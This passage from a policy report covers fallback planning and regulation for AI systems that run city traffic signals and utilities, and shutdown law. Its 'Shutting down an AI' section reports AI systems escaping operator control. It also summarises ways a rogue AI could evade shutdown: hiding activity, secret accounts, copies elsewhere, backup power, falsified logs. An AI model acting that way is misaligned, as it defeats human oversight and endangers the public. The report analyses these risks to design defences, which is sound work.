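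| Stable manual running | Days to months | Staffs the control desk, adjusts the worst junctions and investigates |
| Return or replacement | Weeks to a year | Restarts the AI in steps or brings in a successor |

A cabinet can switch itself when the heartbeat stops, and a duty engineer who sees dangerous commands should be able to switch a district, or the whole city, without waiting for lawyers. The formal notice to the operator can follow. Engineers might hesitate if a mistake could lead to a large claim, so the contract should cap what the city owes for a false alarm. If the cap were the part of the fee that depends on results, $1.8 million a year in the example, a false alarm lasting a day would cost the city about $5,000.

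When staff switch to fallback, the controller may still be sending commands. CISA recommends that emergency plans assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. The city should therefore cut the connection first, then confirm from cameras or a call to someone on the street that the signals have changed. If 2% of the cabinets failed to switch, crews would have to visit 24 junctions, which would take two crews 12 hours at an hour per junction. The city should therefore decide in advance which junctions to visit first, such as those near hospitals.

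Once manual running is stable, the main danger is exhaustion. The twelve engineers can barely cover the desk, so the city would need the operator's staff or outside engineers to adjust timings and find out what went wrong. The city should also warn others that use the same software.

A deadline for the last stage, perhaps 90 days after the takeover, would stop the fallback from becoming permanent by default. The city would then choose between returning control to the operator and ending the contract. If it returns control, the AI should go through the same staged trial as a software update, because traffic will have adapted to the fixed plans and the controller's old settings may no longer fit.

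Drills show whether the plan works. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS and E-ISAC called it critical to rehearse cutting remote access and separating the control system from other networks. Small drills can easily miss faults. If 24 of the 1,200 cabinets would fail to switch, a drill on 24 randomly chosen cabinets would miss them all about six times in ten, while a drill on 150 would find at least one about 96% of the time. Testing 100 different cabinets a month would cover the whole city every year. At least one drill a year should take place without the operator's help, since a bankrupt firm might not respond.

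### Do standby staff cancel the savings?

A city may hire an AI operator partly to employ fewer people, so paying a team to stand by can seem to defeat the purpose. If each of the twelve engineers costs $150,000 a year, the team costs $1.8 million, or 15% of the operator's fee. If the city expected to save $1.5 million a year by outsourcing the signals, the standby team would cost more than the city saved.

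Much of the team's work is useful even if the city never steps in. The city already needs two engineers to test updates and one or two to check the fallback plans. Engineers who could run the signals also strengthen the city's position at renewal, when the existing firm could otherwise add up to $4 million a year to its price. Reducing that increase by only $1 million a year would cover more than half the team's cost.

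Results from San Antonio, Texas, help show how much the fallback itself is worth. According to a fact sheet from Texas A&M, upgrading and retiming signals at 793 junctions saved drivers $159 million a year in delays, or about $200,000 per junction. At that rate, poor timings at 1,200 junctions would cost drivers about $20 million a month. The figure comes from a "success story" and includes the effect of new equipment. If only half the savings came from the timings, a month on outdated plans would cost drivers about $10 million.

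If the operator drafts the plans and the city checks them, keeping them current costs about $225,000 a year. That is worth paying if the chance of a month-long takeover is more than about 2% a year. If five city engineers do all the work, it costs $750,000 a year, and the chance has to be at least 7.5% to justify it. For signals, the cheaper method is probably justified, but the more expensive one is doubtful. Drivers get the benefit, but the money comes out of the city's budget.

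For other systems, the answer depends mainly on how quickly harm follows when the controller stops. Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Where people have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can take over by hand. Where a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is essential, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the process.

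| System | Time before serious harm | Reasonable standby |
|---|---|---|
| Parking charges | Weeks or longer | A fixed tariff and no standby staff |
| Traffic signals | Hours, if the stored plans work | Current plans, a small team and a contractor on call |
| Water pumping | Hours, while the tanks hold water | Level switches and crews who regularly run the pumps by hand |
| Chemical dosing in drinking water | Minutes to hours | Automatic shut-off and qualified staff on every shift |
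| Balancing a power grid | Seconds | Automatic control by fixed rules and a control room staffed day and night |

The times are rough and depend on the local system. A town with one small water tank has much less time than a city with several reservoirs.

In the last two rows, a safe service needs the staff, so a government should not count their wages among the savings it expects from AI. It can still save in other ways, for example on energy, which Swissgrid's autopilot buys more cheaply while the control room stays staffed. If a firm's offer to run a water treatment plant is attractive only because it would remove the night shift, the government should turn it down.

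## Oversight powers outside the contract

Step-in rights, escrow and fallback plans all depend on a contract, which binds only the parties that signed it. If an AI operator rents its model from a large AI company, that company can refuse every term the city proposes. If a private utility runs the system under a state licence, the city may have no contract with anyone. A statute can cover the operator, the AI company and the utility.

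### Why some powers need a statute

The parties to a contract can change it by agreement. In 2018 Indiana took on wider obligations to its toll road operator in return for $1 billion, and a city with a budget gap could similarly give up its right to test software updates. The city could not waive a duty that state law imposes on every operator, because only the legislature can change the law.

Public authorities also have reasons to go easy on their operators. Williamson observed that officials who chose a firm do not want to admit a mistake. Chicago now receives 5% of the parking meter company's net income, so anything that raises the company's costs reduces the amount the city receives. A regulator that did not sign the contract and earns nothing from it avoids both problems, although it may come to depend on the firm for information and adopt the firm's point of view.

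Regulators created by statute have influenced concessions. Guasch found renegotiation less likely where a regulator was already in place when the government awarded the contract. In Puerto Rico, the Supreme Court ruled against LUMA's extension partly because it lacked a certificate from the energy regulator.

Statutes are too slow and general to set the details of a service, such as the longest acceptable wait at each pedestrian crossing, so a city still needs a good contract.

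### When a new rule costs the government money

A government can usually regulate a firm it has a contract with, but it may have to compensate the firm, most commonly because the contract requires it. Lawyers distinguish general changes in the law, which affect most businesses, from specific changes, which affect the operator's industry, and discriminatory changes, which single out the operator or its project. Under Britain's standard PPP contracts, the authority paid for specific and discriminatory changes, while the operator bore the running costs of general ones.

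Suppose a state requires an independent test of every update to an AI controller that runs public equipment. The tests cost $600,000 a year for the firm with the invented $12 million contract to run 1,200 traffic signals. If the contract protects the firm against every change in the law, the city pays $3 million over five years for a rule it did not make. Chicago had this problem when Illinois let drivers with disabled placards park free. If the contract protects the firm only against discriminatory changes, the firm should bear the cost.

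The firm could still argue that the rule discriminates against it. If it is the only firm in the state that runs signals with AI, a rule about AI signals would mainly affect it, even if the wording is general, and a clause like Indiana's on adverse actions could require the government to compensate the firm. New contracts should therefore list AI safety rules among the changes that the operator pays for.

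American courts have long held that a state cannot sign away its power to protect the public. In 1867 Mississippi gave a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years. A new constitution soon banned lotteries, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). But a government that promises to bear the cost of a rule change can be held to that promise. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset towards their required capital. Congress ended the practice in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Court held that Congress could change the rule but that the government owed the banks damages.

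Property law protects owners even without a contract. To decide whether the government owes compensation, American courts usually weigh how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. A firm required to spend 5% of its fee on safety tests would almost certainly lose a claim for compensation. It would have a better claim if the government took possession of its property. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed a coal company compensation for taking over its mine in 1943 to avert a strike. A government is therefore much less likely to owe compensation if it orders a firm to switch off its controller than if it seizes the firm's servers and runs them.

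Trade secrets can count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged the federal environmental agency's use and disclosure of its test data. The Court found that the company could be owed compensation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because by then it knew what the agency could do with them. A legislature that wants auditors to see AI operators' models and logs should make clear that they will have access before the firms hand anything over.

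Investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. Investors usually claim that a rule amounts to expropriation or that the government treated them unfairly. Azurix won on unfair treatment but not on expropriation. Ordinary safety rules generally survive such claims. The Canadian company Methanex claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with its product. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2005. They reasoned that a non-discriminatory rule adopted for a public purpose and by a fair process is not expropriation unless the government had promised the investor not to adopt such a rule.

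| Source of the claim | Who can use it | When the government usually pays | When it usually does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The operator | The contract protects against that kind of change | The contract leaves the risk with the operator |
| US property law | Any owner | It takes possession, breaks a promise of secrecy or wipes out nearly all the value | A safety rule raises costs |
| Investment treaty | Investors from countries with a treaty | It breaks a specific promise or acts unfairly | A general rule follows a fair process |

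Germany faced both property and treaty claims over nuclear power. It extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, then reversed the decision in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster and set early closing dates. The Constitutional Court upheld the closures in 2016 but required compensation for some lost output and for some investments companies had made because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.4 billion. The Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.4 billion of this and dropped its treaty claim.

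In most of these cases, the government paid because of an earlier promise. Passing the rules before cities sign long contracts with AI operators is therefore much cheaper than passing them afterwards.

### New York asks for an inventory

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order requires "a complete inventory" of AI uses, along with the utilities' policies and procedures. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and identify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

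The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes both software that forecasts power cuts and software that opens a valve. Utility Dive lists uses including predicting outages, analysing drone footage of trees, answering customers and finding spare grid capacity for large users. None of these is clearly an AI controller, and the inventories could be the first reliable evidence of whether New York's utilities have any.

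Twice-yearly reports suit slow-changing equipment better than software. An operator that updated its controller every two weeks would release about 13 versions between reports. The inquiry also does not limit how utilities may use AI, although the commission plans to compare their procedures with accepted standards.

The commission already has some power to act on what it finds. The state's Public Service Law, as published by the New York State Senate, lets it order "reasonable improvements" to gas and electricity companies' works and to their "devices, apparatus and property". It could probably use this power to make a utility install manual controls. Using it to ban a software update would be harder to justify, and a clear statute would avoid the dispute. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the legislature amended the law in 2023 and the commission proposed detailed rules in June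 2025 (Hodgson Russ, a law firm, in *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy*).

Connecticut may follow New York. On 13 October its attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review (Roman, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). The state's consumer counsel joined the petition, which would go further than New York's order in some ways. In their announcement, reproduced in Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*, the two officials ask for the level of human oversight of each system and include outside vendors. They cite California wildfires that grew to ten times the size an AI forecast had predicted, but do not compare that forecast with a conventional one.

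In Arizona, a utility commissioner opened a docket mainly to explore how AI could improve reliability and customer service (Priest, *Power play*). Utility commissions are becoming AI regulators without any general AI law, as New York University's CSMaP describes in *The Hidden Regulators*. But they oversee only utilities, so a firm that ran a city's traffic signals would normally fall outside their authority.

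### Montana's two versions

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) proposed a much stronger rule for critical infrastructure that AI controlled wholly or partly. The introduced version required whoever used the AI to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to test a fallback for keeping the facility running without the AI, and review that fallback every year.

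The version the governor signed on 16 April 2025 dropped both duties. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the user "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, and a plan the firm has already written for federal purposes is enough. A water company could therefore comply with a document written after its AI had taken over the pumps, without testing whether the staff could run them.

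The act also covers fewer systems because it applies only to "critical" AI that makes consequential decisions or is a substantial factor in them. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), its exceptions exclude many routine tasks.

The bill's preamble acknowledged technology leaders' warnings that some powerful systems could seriously threaten public health and safety. It also stated that government restrictions on computing could infringe rights to property and free expression and hold back growth. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, told Pluribus News that most states were going the wrong way because of "fear-mongering" and that this was unfair to business.

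Neither argument directly addresses the fallback rule. Stronger objections would be the cost to a small rural water system and the vagueness of "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean ten seconds for a grid and a day for a reservoir. A regulator could answer both by setting different limits for different systems. Costs would still vary, but a small utility with level switches and a few pumps might already have the fallback it needs.

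The act may also make a later rule harder to pass. Apart from this section, it mainly protects a right to own and use computing resources. Any state restriction that infringes the right must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, the strictest test American courts apply. A manual control rule for water plants might pass the test, but an operator could challenge it in court, which would take time and money. Terms that a city agrees with its own operator should be easier to defend, since the operator has accepted them.

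### The EU's AI Act

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act covers safety components in digital infrastructure, roads, water, gas, heating and electricity. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A traffic signal controller that could show green in conflicting directions would probably qualify, but software that only buys the cheapest electricity might not.

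Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. The system must let a person bring it to a halt in a safe state. Whoever uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and suspend use if it becomes dangerous. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported to the authorities within two days. Suppliers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

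These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems, largely because the technical standards that firms need to comply were late. Systems already on the market by the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a system that a private operator uses may not fall into this group. An operator that installed its controllers in 2026 could therefore run them outside the Act for years if it avoided significant design changes.

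National authorities can demand documents and training data, and source code if nothing else is sufficient. They can order a supplier to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, usually within 15 working days. Suppliers assess their own infrastructure systems, so no outside body has to approve one before it goes into use.

The Act does not require a utility to keep its service running after pressing an AI system's stop button. It mentions backup plans only as one way to make a system robust. Other EU laws partly fill this gap. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, requires energy, water and transport companies to plan for business continuity and manage their suppliers' security risks, but it does not specifically require them to practise working without AI.

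### What banks' regulators can do to a software company

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Legislators worried that many firms rely on the same few technology companies, which is also a risk with AI operators.

DORA sets minimum terms for contracts between a financial firm and its technology suppliers. Every contract must describe the service, list where the supplier keeps the data and guarantee that the firm can recover the data if the supplier goes bankrupt. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also include:

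- measurable performance targets
- contingency plans that the supplier has tested
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its regulator
- an exit plan with a transition period during which the supplier keeps working

A bank therefore does not have to negotiate for these terms, and a supplier that refuses them loses the whole EU market for critical financial services. A small city would benefit even more from such a law, since it has much less bargaining power than a bank.

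DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose them based on how many firms depend on them, how much damage a failure would do and how hard they are to replace. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed millions of computers the year before, was not on the list. Supervisors can therefore miss a supplier that matters, especially one whose software is cheap and runs almost everywhere.

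The supervisors can demand information from these suppliers and inspect their offices. If a supplier refuses, the supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months.

Their power over the supplier's conduct is weaker. They issue recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. This threat works only if the banks can manage without the supplier. An order to stop using a cloud service that runs half a country's payments would be hard to carry out, which is presumably why the law also requires exit plans.

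### Shutting down an AI

In the summer of 2026, several AI systems escaped their operators' controls. In July, two US congressmen introduced a bill to let the federal government shut down rogue models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). One of them was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill and calls the effort bipartisan. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not settled who would use such a switch, what it would turn off or when they would be justified in using it.

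California's legislature had passed a related bill in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. His objection has some force for infrastructure, since the bill would have covered a large chatbot but not a small model running a city's signals.

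AI companies are building their own controls. After agents escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems run across many machines, so they can't be shut down by unplugging just one.

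A Brown University white paper examines what would happen if officials tried to cut the electricity anyway. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They describe six steps, from the most precise to the least:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Its developer or user | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
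| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | The centre's operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force networks to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials must reach many firms, and one missed route is enough |
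| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the centre running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The paper's most concrete evidence is that data centres kept running on backup power in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Its legal conclusion covers only American authorities and the data centres where frontier models run for users. Colgan and colleagues set aside emergencies so large that officials would ignore legal obstacles, and agents that can quickly move to other machines. In their example, a firm's hacking agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and gives the firm false logs. They think the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts if the companies involved did not act.

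An AI operator's client has an easier task. A city can stop a model from controlling its signals by cutting the connection at its own end, without having to find a data centre or stop the model everywhere. This would not be enough if the agent had also broken into the city's other systems, as in the Brown example.

### Keeping the service running

Shutting down an AI that runs a public system can cause an emergency. Suppose one model runs the traffic signals in 40 cities, each with 1,200 junctions, and a federal official orders the model's owner to turn it off at nine in the morning. Every city switches to its stored timing plans at the same moment. If 2% of the junctions fail to switch, crews have to visit 960 of them, and the cities cannot lend each other staff because they all have the same problem. The official might not know that the signals depended on the model.

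Most of the rules and proposals concern stopping the AI more than continuing without it:

| Rule or proposal | Can someone stop the AI? | Must the service continue without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's bill as introduced | Yes | Yes, with a tested fallback |
| Montana's act | No specific duty | Only if the firm's policy covers it |
| California's vetoed 2024 bill | Yes, the developer | No, but the developer had to consider disruption |
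| EU AI Act | Yes, the user | No |
| DORA, for finance | Regulators can make firms suspend a service | Yes, with continuity and exit plans |

Montana's original bill was the only one of the five that required both for public infrastructure. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current American shutdown proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. In a water system, carrying out a shutdown decision includes having someone at the pumps.

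### What a regulator would need

A regulator first needs information. It should have an inventory like New York's that lists each controller's version, the firms that supply and host it, how much it may do without human involvement, and the date of its last successful fallback drill. Operators should report major updates when they happen and serious failures within a day or two. An official considering shutting down a model could also use the inventory to see which cities depend on it.

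The regulator also needs the power to test the controllers itself. Contracts can give each city audit rights, but 40 cities would then pay for 40 sets of tests on much the same software. If each spent $500,000 a year on two engineers and a simulator, the total would be $20 million. A shared laboratory with four times one city's staff and equipment would cost $2 million. The saving would be less than $18 million because each city would still have to test its own settings and fallback. Small cities that could not afford any testing would gain the most. A fee on operators could pay for the laboratory, though they would pass at least some of it on to their customers.

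When a test fails, the regulator should be able to order a repair by a certain date, a return to the previous version, or a switch to fallback control. In an emergency, it should be able to act first and hold a hearing within days. Before suspending a controller, the regulator must know that the fallback works, since suspension could do more harm than the fault if it doesn't. A wrong order about a chemical dosing system could be dangerous within minutes, so the regulator would need engineers who understand the equipment. Many state regulators would have to hire them.

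The statute should also settle who pays for an order. As with a step-in, an operator should bear the cost of an order that its own failure made necessary. If the regulator was wrong to issue the order, the operator might recover its direct costs but not its lost profit, so that fear of a large claim does not stop officials from acting.

The power to supervise shared suppliers is the hardest to create. American rules for the high-voltage grid require utilities to manage the security risks of what they buy, but place no duty on the vendors. The Bank Service Company Act is a better model because it lets federal regulators examine firms that do certain work for banks as if the banks were doing it themselves. A similar law for infrastructure could cover AI operators, the companies whose models they rent and the cloud companies that host those models.

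A state could not easily inspect a supplier in another state or country. If the supplier refused access, the state could still order its own utilities to stop using it, as European regulators can order banks to do. It would have to stagger the replacements, because making 40 cities replace the same controller in the same week would cause the kind of failure the order was meant to prevent.
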